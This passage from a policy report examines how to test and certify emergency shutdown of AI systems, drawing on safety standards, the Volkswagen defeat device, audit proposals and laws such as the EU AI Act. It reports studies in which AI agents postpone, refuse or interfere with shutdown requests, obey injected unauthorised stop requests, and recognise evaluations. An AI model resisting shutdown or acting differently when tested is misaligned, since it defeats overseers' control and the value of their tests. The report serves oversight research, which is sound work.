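The best-known standard of this kind for autonomous machines is UL 4600, written mainly for road vehicles. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case that covers essentially everything relevant to safety, and lists many points for developers to consider. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the standard's extension to lorries. According to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*, the safety case must show that the developer adequately tested and analysed the initial vehicle and each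 software update. An update is therefore a reason to re-examine the safety case, whereas a component certificate may no longer apply after an update.

UL 4600 is weaker on independence. It requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor can work for the company being assessed. In the first edition, the assessor mainly checked that the safety case was complete and traceable, while the development team judged its technical content. The second edition gave the assessor a more substantial role. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Philip Koopman, the standard's main author, encourages companies to use an outside assessor. It adds that a company gets no special certificate for complying and may never announce that it has. UL Solutions calls an independent third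 party "crucial", but it also sells such assessments.

The developer does not have to publish the safety case either, so outsiders may learn less from a thorough review of a whole vehicle than from a one-page certificate for one of its sensors.

A safety case can also become a formality that safety engineers call "paper safety", in which documents only confirm what the developer had already decided. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see this risk in safety cases for advanced AI. They think too much of that work justifies a finished system on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument. They say that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety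 cases. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired.

Starting the review early is especially useful for an emergency shutdown. Giving the AI and the backup controller separate login services costs little while the pumping station is still being designed. If both are already running when a reviewer finds that they share a login service, the managers have a reason to argue that sharing is acceptable, because separating them would cost more.

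### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable in June 2018 and again in September. Both declarations covered the whole dam, so the failure can't be explained by certifying only one component.

The conflict of interest is well established. Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, hired and paid the engineers who assessed it. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for a sudden loss of strength in the waste, meaning the dam was 9 per cent stronger than it had to be. Specialists commonly recommend at least 1.3 for that case. In a May 2018 e-mail that investigators later obtained, one of the engineers expected the dam to miss the target and Vale to press their firm on whether it would sign anyway.

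Whether that pressure produced the declarations is disputed. In January 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged 11 people from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide, and accused the companies of working together to hide the dam's condition. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and maintains that its declarations followed the Brazilian rules of the time and that the operator was responsible for the dam's safety. Investigators also disagree about what set off the collapse. An expert panel appointed by Vale's lawyers blamed slow deformation and heavy rain, while a later study pointed to drilling in the dam. Both concluded that the waste had suddenly started behaving like a liquid. The panel also found that the dam's instruments had shown no significant movement beforehand.

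The engineers therefore could not have relied on the instruments for a warning, but they did have the figure of 1.09. People who saw only that the dam was "stable" could not know how small the margin was, even if every engineer had acted in good faith. A supervisor who passes the pumping station's shutdown should likewise publish the times, because a pass against the 12-minute deadline does not distinguish a shutdown that took six minutes from one that took 11 minutes 50 seconds.

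### Assurance levels for AI companies

Auditors of AI companies often have less access than the engineers at Brumadinho did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of a company that develops the most advanced AI. At the lowest level, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, the auditor should be able to detect deliberate deception by the company.

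| Level | Typical length and rough cost | Access | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several model versions; a little internal information | Achievable | Differences between documents and practice; concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's inner workings; internal records; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
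| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models; authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027 | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks; surprise inspections; several audit teams | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and these organisations would probably gain work if companies accepted the proposal. The levels are still useful because their descriptions include what each kind of audit cannot find, which certificates often leave out.

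Under the proposal, each finding would come with the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true, rather than after a fixed period. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as who makes decisions and how the company responds to incidents, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes from day to day, such as the system's settings.

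For an emergency shutdown, this would mean checking once or twice a year who has the authority to stop the AI, and holding a new drill after each new model. A program could check daily whether the stop panel can still reach every agent. If the company moved its agents to a new login service, the finding that it could cut them off would lapse the same day.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine companies as a whole, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A company might have a reliable stop for its public chatbot while its internal agents, which have wider permissions, run on machines that the stop doesn't reach. As with the certified float switch, the auditor could truthfully report that the chatbot's shutdown worked, and readers could wrongly conclude that the company can stop its agents too.

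The methods listed for the four levels do not include a shutdown drill. At level 1, auditors can only send requests to a model, so they cannot test whether the company can switch it off. At level 2, they could interview the staff on call, read the records of past incidents, and ask to watch a drill. They would have the authority to examine every part of the shutdown only at level 3 and above.

### Is outside certification worth having?

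An outside certifier can examine things that customers can't. A manufacturer may show a certifier the confidential design of a float switch, and an AI company may let one test an unreleased model, but neither will do this for every buyer. But Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products, and that companies that allow more access can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. They suggest having a small team examine secret documents in a sealed-off workspace, as is done in company mergers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

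A shutdown drill requires less access to confidential information than most AI audits. A witness can check whether an agent's old password still works without seeing how the model works or what data trained it. But the company has to let someone interrupt its systems, and that permission may be harder to get than documents.

Certificates also make products easier to compare, since a buyer can ask two suppliers for the same integrity level. But suppliers may learn to satisfy the checklist, and a certifier may then confirm that a safety system is in place without checking that it works, as the auditors at Buncefield did. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and criteria, which makes it harder to prepare for a checklist. But if every auditor chooses different tests, the results are no longer comparable. A reasonable compromise is a fixed set of drills that every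 operator has to pass, followed by a few that the supervisor picks on the day.

The third benefit is pressure to make repairs. A station that fails its own drill can put off the repair until next year's budget, but it has a reason to act promptly if it also loses a certificate that its insurer requires. This works only if the certifier is willing to withhold the certificate, and a certifier that depends on the operator for its income has a reason to issue it anyway.

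Gujarat is the best evidence that this can change. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, which would serve some of the same purpose as the repeat checks in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder to copy. The Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, while Brundage and colleagues identify a shortage of qualified auditors as one of the most urgent problems for advanced AI. If only three firms can do the work, they will keep auditing the same few companies, whoever pays. Repeat checks may also expose fewer errors in AI audits, because a company's ability to control its AI is harder to measure than pollution.

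### A certificate for a shutdown

As of early October 2026, no public certificate appears to be based on both a witnessed shutdown of an advanced AI system and a test of the fallback that took over. Certifiers do assess the equipment around such a system, including devices like the standstill controller, and most of the methods for assessing the whole procedure exist.

For the pumping station, a useful certificate would give the software versions and times from the shutdown record, and state who chose the scenarios and dates, who paid the supervisor and how many drills took place at night. It would list every failed or aborted drill, with the repair and the retest. It would also list the changes that invalidate it, such as a new model or a new login service, and give an expiry date in case nobody reports such a change. If the station had passed 12 drills and had no other evidence, the certificate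 should not state a PFD below 22 per cent.

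## Does an AI behave in a drill as it would in an emergency?

A limit such as 22 per cent is valid only if the system behaves in a drill as it would in a real emergency. For a valve, this depends mostly on the test conditions. A valve may pass a test at low pressure and then stick at the higher pressure of an emergency. At the same pressure, it behaves the same way in both, because it cannot detect why someone is closing it.

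A software controller may receive information that distinguishes a drill from an emergency. During the pumping station's drill, the tank starts almost empty, the clock shows a weekday morning, and the gauge's signal comes from a technician's test device. An AI that receives any of this as data could respond differently on drill days, even if nobody intended it to, much as hospital staff seem to work a little differently in inspection weeks.

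### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators test a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a rig that holds the car in place while its wheels turn on rollers. The driver follows a published speed profile. The main American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the profile is published, anyone can repeat the test, but manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

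On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling cars with software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars turned their emissions controls fully on only during a test, and in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that about 590,000 of the cars were sold in the United States.

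In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the method from the engine software and its technical documents. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If these were in the range expected for a test, as they often were on the road too, the car started in its clean mode. The software then compared the distance covered and the time taken with the profiles of known tests, and switched the car to its dirtier mode once the drive no longer matched any of them. From 2009, some of the checks also ruled out a test if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

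The detection could be inaccurate as long as the software did not mistake a test for a road trip. The opposite error only made the car run clean for longer. An even cruder method had worked for General Motors, whose Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 exceeded carbon monoxide limits when the air conditioning was on, because regulators tested cars with it off.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) exposed the difference in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* by measuring the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, though both met it on the rollers. The third mostly met the limit on the road too, except on hilly routes.

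A difference like this does not prove cheating, because hills and traffic also affect emissions. But none of the cars showed a fault code, and the road trips began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. The measurements were made by CAFEE, a centre at West Virginia University. Its timeline (CAFEE, 2019) dates the tests to spring 2013 and the admission by Volkswagen's engineers about the software to 3 September 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they admitted it after regulators demanded an explanation. The body that commissioned the study had wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, so the discovery was partly luck.

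A test designer can look for such software by varying the test slightly. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) sets out the principle that a small change in test conditions should cause only a small change in emissions. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a car through two variations of the European test cycle. The first stayed within 15 kilometres an hour of the standard speeds and changed nitrogen oxide emissions by only about 24 milligrams per kilometre. The second stayed within 14 kilometres an hour but produced about 3.24 times the nitrogen oxides of the standard cycle, an increase that the first variation alone would have missed.

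Regulators also changed their tests. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) records that the European Union introduced a procedure for measuring emissions in real driving. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the EPA added evaluations designed to find such software. Similarly, testers at the pumping station could freeze the gauge at different levels, pump speeds and times of day, and look for large changes in the AI's behaviour after small changes in the drill.

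### Test recognition in AI models

In the Volkswagen case, engineers wrote the test detection into the software. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, argues that an AI model can learn something similar in training without anyone installing it. Ferrara's definition has three parts: some property of the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the model's behaviour changes with that property without anyone declaring it, and the change improves the test result.

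There is good evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. Ferrara cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models recognised evaluations more often than chance would explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one evaluation and one ordinary conversation, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. But a model that recognises a drill may still behave as it would have if it hadn't. Ferrara's category also includes models that do well on test questions because they have memorised them, so it doesn't show how often recognising a test changes a model's response to a shutdown.

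A company can create the same problem even if the model doesn't detect the test. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, but released a different version. A shutdown drill on a specially prepared version would be equally uninformative, which is one reason to record in the log which version was tested.

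### Requested stops and enforced stops

A drill can measure whether the AI complies with a request to stop and whether an enforced stop works without its compliance. Compliance is evidence of how the AI behaves under the conditions of the drill. Only the enforced stop tests the backstop. The possibility that the AI recognised the drill casts much less doubt on the result of an enforced stop, because cutting the pumps' link to the AI doesn't depend on whether it did.

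If the AI stops when asked and the operator then cuts its access, nobody learns whether the cut would have stopped a running AI. At Salem, a quick manual shutdown similarly hid the failure of the automatic one. The operator should therefore cut the AI's access while it is still sending commands.

The station can also replace the AI with a simple program that sends a harmless command every second and has no code for obeying a stop. If the commands no longer reach the pumps after the cut-off, the enforced stop has worked on that route. The program cannot recognise a drill, so it cannot behave differently in one. However, it tests only the routes it uses, so it needs every permission the AI has.

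Asking the AI to stop before forcing it to is still useful, because an AI that cooperates can leave its work in good order. But waiting a minute for an answer would raise the pumping station's time budget from 10 minutes to 11 and halve its margin. Asking first also adds less protection than it seems to, because one broken network link could block both the request and the enforced stop.

### Measuring compliance with ShutdownMod

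Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, turn recordings of AI agents at work into tests of how models respond to shutdown requests. They cut off a recording at a chosen point, add a shutdown request and give the result to the model under test. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or have the request's digital signature checked to find out whether it came from the authorised operator.

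The researchers used six scenarios: a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt requested by a human overseer, an incident elsewhere that needs the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a nearly exhausted budget. They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections, trying each scenario at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 planned tests. Two of the collections, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, consist of standard test tasks in which agents repair software or work through typed commands. The third, SWE-chat, contains real sessions between developers and coding agents.

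In the table, the first figure is the percentage of requests after which the model chose to stop. The second is the percentage after which it postponed, refused or tried to keep working.

| Model | Software repairs | Typed-command tasks | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4 / 0.9 | 73.9 / 11.7 | 89.9 / 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6 / 3.6 | 71.5 / 8.5 | 97.4 / 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3 / 0.3 | 94.1 / 3.9 | 93.1 / 1.8 |
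| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 / 0.6 | 98.8 / 1.1 | 100 / 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 / 0 | 99.4 / 0.4 | 98.6 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 / 0.03 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 98.0 / 0 |
| Fable 5 | 97.1 / 0.1 | 93.9 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 |

Many of the stop and non-compliance rates don't add up to 100 per cent, because some replies neither registered a stop nor counted as non-compliance. Biyani and colleagues use the non-compliance rate as their main measure, which makes sense for studying resistance, but a shutdown drill should use the stop rate. Fable 5 never counted as non-compliant in the typed-command tasks, yet it registered a stop in only 93.9 per cent of them. Some of the remaining 6.1 per cent may be formatting errors, but an operator who needs the pumps to stop would have to count them as failures.

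The effect of wording depended heavily on the scenario. In the typed-command tasks, Qwen failed to comply with 3.5 per cent of plain instructions to stop and 27.5 per cent of requests that cited an incident. In the developer sessions, it failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of plain instructions and 5.6 per cent of requests that cited an incident. A station that always used the same wording in its drills could therefore get a very good or very bad result by accident. In the software repairs, overall non-compliance also rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end.

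The signature check seems to help a lot. In earlier runs of the typed-command tasks without it, non-compliance was 47.5 per cent for Qwen and 23 per cent for Fable 5. Those runs sampled fewer points per recording, so the comparison is not exact. The researchers also placed unauthorised stop requests, which the agents should have ignored, in files and data that the agents read. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A model that stops for anyone will do well in a compliance drill, but an outsider could interrupt its work, so a good drill includes some requests that the AI should ignore.

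To find out how recognisable the tests were, the researchers asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation.

| Collection | Before the shutdown request | With the shutdown exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Typed-command tasks | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Developer sessions | 0.430 | 0.788 |

With the shutdown exchange included, the developer sessions looked about as test-like as a separate set of genuine conversations, which averaged 0.807. This is encouraging, but the exchange raised the developer sessions' average score by 0.358, so the shutdown request itself still makes a test easier to recognise. The scores come from outside judges, so they don't measure what the seven models recognised. Comparing the three collections can't show whether recognition changed compliance, because they also differ in their tasks, interfaces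 and scoring rules.

ShutdownMod measures only requested stops. The researchers replayed recordings and blocked any commands that the models proposed, so there was no live process to interrupt. They also did not test whether an agent would act to avoid receiving a stop request. Other studies have found that some models sometimes interfere with a shutdown in artificial settings. In one, a September 2026 study of 17 models, this happened in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs and 8.4 per cent of control runs, according to Financial Express. These studies do not show that a model would defeat a properly designed stop in real use.

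### Do artificial scenarios overstate the problem?

A sceptic can argue that these results reflect the tests more than the models. An odd scenario may lead a model to act out the story that the scenario suggests. Some of the failures in ShutdownMod also look harmless. In the typed-command tasks, the most common stated reason for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious, and caution about unexpected instructions is usually good in an agent. In the developer sessions, 46 per cent of the classified failures after a plain instruction to stop came from models that accepted the order but chose the "postpone" option. Four of the seven models gave no non-compliant replies in those sessions, the most realistic of the three collections.

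These are good reasons not to treat a failure rate from an artificial test as a forecast. But failures with innocent causes still matter, because the tank keeps filling whether the AI misunderstands the stop command or refuses it. Doubts about the sender also don't explain all the failures, since 61 per cent of the non-compliant replies in the developer sessions came after the signature check had confirmed the request.

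The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because each model's 3,000 or so replies in the developer sessions came from only 50 sessions. Zero failures in 3,000 independent replies would put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But if all the replies in a session tended to go the same way, the evidence would be closer to 50 tests, and the upper limit would be 5.8 per cent.

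The sceptic's argument also assumes that artificial tests make behaviour look worse, but Volkswagen's cars looked better in the test. An AI that recognises a drill could behave better or worse than it would in an emergency, so the station has to compare its behaviour in drills with its behaviour elsewhere.

### Making drills harder to recognise

A drill is unannounced to an AI only if nothing the AI can read mentions it, including calendars, work orders, staff messages and the names of test accounts. This removes the easiest clues, but a safe drill still differs from an emergency in ways the AI may detect, such as the nearly empty tank. An AI that remembers earlier sessions may also learn what drills look like.

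Tests drawn from real operating records solve part of this problem. The station could replay last month's instrument readings, which include a full tank and a busy night shift, to a copy of the AI and add a stop request at different points without risking an overflow. But a recording can't react to what the AI does, so testers learn little from a replay after the AI's first few responses. The records may also contain no emergency, in which case the testers have to invent the most important part of the test.

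Replays make it easy to vary one clue at a time, as Ferrara proposes. Suppose the AI stops in 198 of 200 replays in which the data identifies the technician's test device, and in 180 of 200 otherwise identical replays in which it doesn't. That gap of nine percentage points is far too large to be chance, so the testers can conclude that this clue affects whether the AI stops. This method finds only the clues that someone thought to vary. Contag and colleagues could check their suspicions against a diagram of Volkswagen's detection logic, but an AI model has no such diagram.

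The closest equivalent to measuring cars on the road is to compare drills with ordinary planned stops. If the station stops its AI every week for maintenance, it can record how long the AI takes to comply and whether the AI sends any commands afterwards. These stops happen anyway, and far more often than drills. If the AI ignored one request in 20 in ordinary use, about 50 weekly stops would have a 92 per cent chance of revealing it within a year. Twelve drills would have only a 46 per cent chance, even if the AI ignored requests just as often in drills.

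A gap between the two would be a reason to investigate, as it was with the cars, but it might have an innocent cause, such as the AI being busier when maintenance is due. Finding no gap would be reassuring about routine stops but much less so about emergencies. A planned stop usually comes at a convenient moment, and an AI that stops readily between tasks may not do so when a tank is nearly full and its instructions are to keep the water flowing.

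Where agents work together, the station also has to test them together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that agents that would each accept a shutdown alone can fail to do so as a group. The result is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. The station could sensibly start with the groups that share work, and each test should end with the independent check that no activity remains. The operator should still run the enforced stop on all ten agents at once, because it has to work whichever of them are cooperating.

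## What do laws and standards require, and what do AI developers disclose?

The main AI laws and bills of 2026 require a way to stop the system, but none sets a deadline for testing the stop. An operator who never tried an enforced stop on ten agents at once would therefore probably break no AI law.

A rule can require an operator to have an emergency stop, to test it at regular intervals, or to let an independent party check it. Buncefield's unconnected red button could have satisfied a rule that only required a stop, but not one that required a yearly test. A single test before the system goes into use is not enough, because later software changes can disable a working stop.

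### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. If the pumping station served a town and a fault in its AI could endanger people, the AI would probably count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. Article 15 allows suppliers to make a system robust through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require redundancy. The safe state in Article 14 is that of the AI system, so on a narrow reading, an AI that halted cleanly but left the pumps it controlled running at full speed would comply.

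Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier must show that the system meets the requirements, in a procedure called conformity assessment. For AI in infrastructure, the supplier carries out this assessment without an outside body. The supplier must test the system before sale and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but the Act sets no interval for testing the stop once the system is in use.

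The supplier's instructions must list the maintenance the system needs and how often it is due, and the operator must follow them. If a supplier included a monthly test of the stop, the operator would have to run it, even though the Act itself does not require periodic tests.

None of these requirements applies to the pumping station yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

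### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most direct American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would apply to any company that offers others an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. Each company would have to be able to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system.

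When writing rules under the bill, the department would have to consider measures milder than shutdown, such as slowing the system or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it would not have to require a backup, so a company might comply by switching off its model and leaving customers to find their own backup.

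The department could order a shutdown once it determined that a serious incident had occurred. One kind of serious incident is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds count even if they cause no damage, such as an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. The company would then have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

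The department would then have to verify the shutdown through an audit, an on-site inspection, operating data or some other forensic review. This independent check would examine a real shutdown rather than a rehearsed one, so if the stop had failed, inspectors would find out during an emergency. The bill sets no time limit in minutes or hours for the shutdown itself.

It does not require periodic drills. The department could perhaps add them to its rules, or to the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days, but it would not have to. Two other clauses would affect companies that held drills anyway.

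The first forgives a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is a sensible way to encourage testing, because a company that tested its emergency stop, found that it didn't work and repaired it within two weeks would be protected. But because the 30 days start only at discovery, the clause, read literally, would also protect a company that had never tested its stop, discovered the fault when the government ordered a shutdown, and repaired it three weeks later. A court seems unlikely to accept that argument for a stop that failed in an emergency, when the fines can reach $20 million a day, but the wording leaves room for it.

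The other clause excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from the definition of an incident. (Red-teaming means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses.) An AI that resisted a stop during a drill would therefore not trigger the duty to report to the government within 15 days. This removes one reason to avoid hard drills, but it also means the regulator might never learn of a failed one. The public would learn even less, because the bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests.

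Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the same exclusion may leave out the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The breach began in an internal test. A lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A harder objection to answer would be that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model.

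On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. It will have to start again if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants it passed by then, and it has some support in the other party. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* quotes Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, in favour of requiring a kill switch, although he opposes a pause in AI development.

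Two other bills deal with parts of the problem. The AI INSIGHT Act concerns agents on the US government's civilian computer systems. The bill's sponsor says it would let agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit their access and shut them off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The FRONTIER Act is a broader bill on overseeing advanced AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's two authors was adding audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

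### State orders and official advice

California's executive order of 18 September 2026, which set up the expert panel on a kill switch, also seeks ongoing independent verification. But the panel still has to work out what a kill switch for advanced AI should be, so verifiers have nothing to test yet.

Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, signed a narrower order five days later. MeriTalk reports that it covers state purchasing and calls for safeguards including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. A buyer can ask for a shutdown drill without waiting for a law. Oregon could, for example, refuse to pay for a system until the supplier had shown state officials that its emergency stop and fallback work.

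Montana came closest to requiring a regular check of the shutdown mechanism. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*, the bill introduced in January 2025 would have required private operators that used AI to manage critical infrastructure to have a way to shut down the AI and return control to people. They would also have needed a risk management policy with fallback mechanisms. They would have had to review that policy every year, but they could have done so without testing the shutdown mechanism. The legislature amended the bill before it became law that April, and the enacted version appears to require mainly the written policy.

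Official guidance tends to be more detailed than these laws, but it is voluntary. For example, the interim advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued in August 2026 includes controls for cutting agents off from the network and from their model. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published guidance on AI in industrial control systems. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to build in fail-safes, so that an AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. The pumping station's high-level cut-off fits this description fairly well.

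### Industries that already have to test

American chemical plants have to do much more. The federal process safety rule, which applies to sites with large quantities of listed hazardous chemicals, requires written emergency shutdown procedures that state when a shutdown is required and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. A plant would be breaking the law if nobody had the authority to stop the process, as appeared to be the case on paper at Carlucci and colleagues' generic AI company.

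The rule also requires employers to inspect and test shutdown systems. It sets no fixed interval, but employers must follow the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice, and test more often if experience shows the need. Each record must give the date, the person who did the test, the equipment and the result. Employers must audit their compliance with the whole rule at least every three years, though their own staff may do the audit.

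EU rules on algorithmic trading are a closer comparison, because they concern software that changes often. An investment firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Every year it must assess its own systems and controls, and its risk managers write a report that its internal auditors, if it has any, must check. The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. The firm must also test its continuity arrangements every year and be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

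A kill function of this kind would have helped Knight Capital but would not have been enough, because a faulty router that stays connected can send new orders a moment after the firm cancels the old ones.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had the most demanding requirements. Nuclear plants must exercise their emergency plans every two years, with further drills in between, and the commission's inspectors evaluate the exercises. The scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle, and plants should not prepare participants in ways that let them anticipate the events. Staff practice the plan while the reactor keeps running, so breakers like those that jammed at Salem need separate tests.

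| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Stop capability | Periodic test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No fixed interval | For infrastructure, the supplier assesses itself |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Bill in a House committee | Yes | No | Yes, after a government order |
| California executive order | Signed; panel to study a kill switch | Under study | None set | Sought |
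| Oregon executive order | Signed; purchasing safeguards in development | To be considered | None set | Reviews planned |
| Montana bill, as introduced | Amended before it became law in 2025 | Yes | Yearly review of the policy only | No |
| British and CISA-led guidance | Advice | Recommended | No legal duty | No legal duty |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Binding | Yes | Yearly | Mostly internal |
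| US process safety rule | Binding | Yes, where the plant has shutdown systems | Yes, at an interval based on engineering practice | Audit every three years, possibly internal |
| US nuclear emergency exercises | Binding | Covered by separate reactor rules | Every two years | Yes, by the regulator |

Regulators wrote some of the older rules after accidents at trading firms and chemical plants, when they could see which equipment had failed. They also agreed on what a test should look like. AI regulators have less evidence of failures and less agreement about tests, which may explain why they have begun by requiring a shutdown capability.

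### What developers have promised

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, in December 2023. The framework said that an internal advisory group would call for safety drills, and recommended at least one a year. The drills were for practising default responses to fast-moving emergencies, including under business pressure. The revised version of April 2025 no longer seems to include this promise.

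OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice, also mentions no exercise in which anybody stops a model. The framework counts the inability to shut down a model reliably as a form of "loss of control", one of the four severe risks it covers. It says that OpenAI has an incident response plan, with teams that investigate and contain incidents. It also says that the company will assess at least once every 12 months whether the framework is adequate and, for the EU code, whether the company has followed it.

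The same framework is more specific about computer security. OpenAI tests the controls that protect its models and data through penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, and audits against named standards. It could describe tests of its shutdown procedure in the same way without helping attackers much. OpenAI may well hold drills anyway, and its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity is more precise than anything in the framework. But outsiders have no published commitment to check OpenAI's practice against.

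Most other promises concern the release of new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most advanced AI, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published policies by December 2025 and that nine of these policies set conditions for halting deployment plans. These conditions are useful, but not releasing a model is much easier than switching off one that thousands of businesses depend on.

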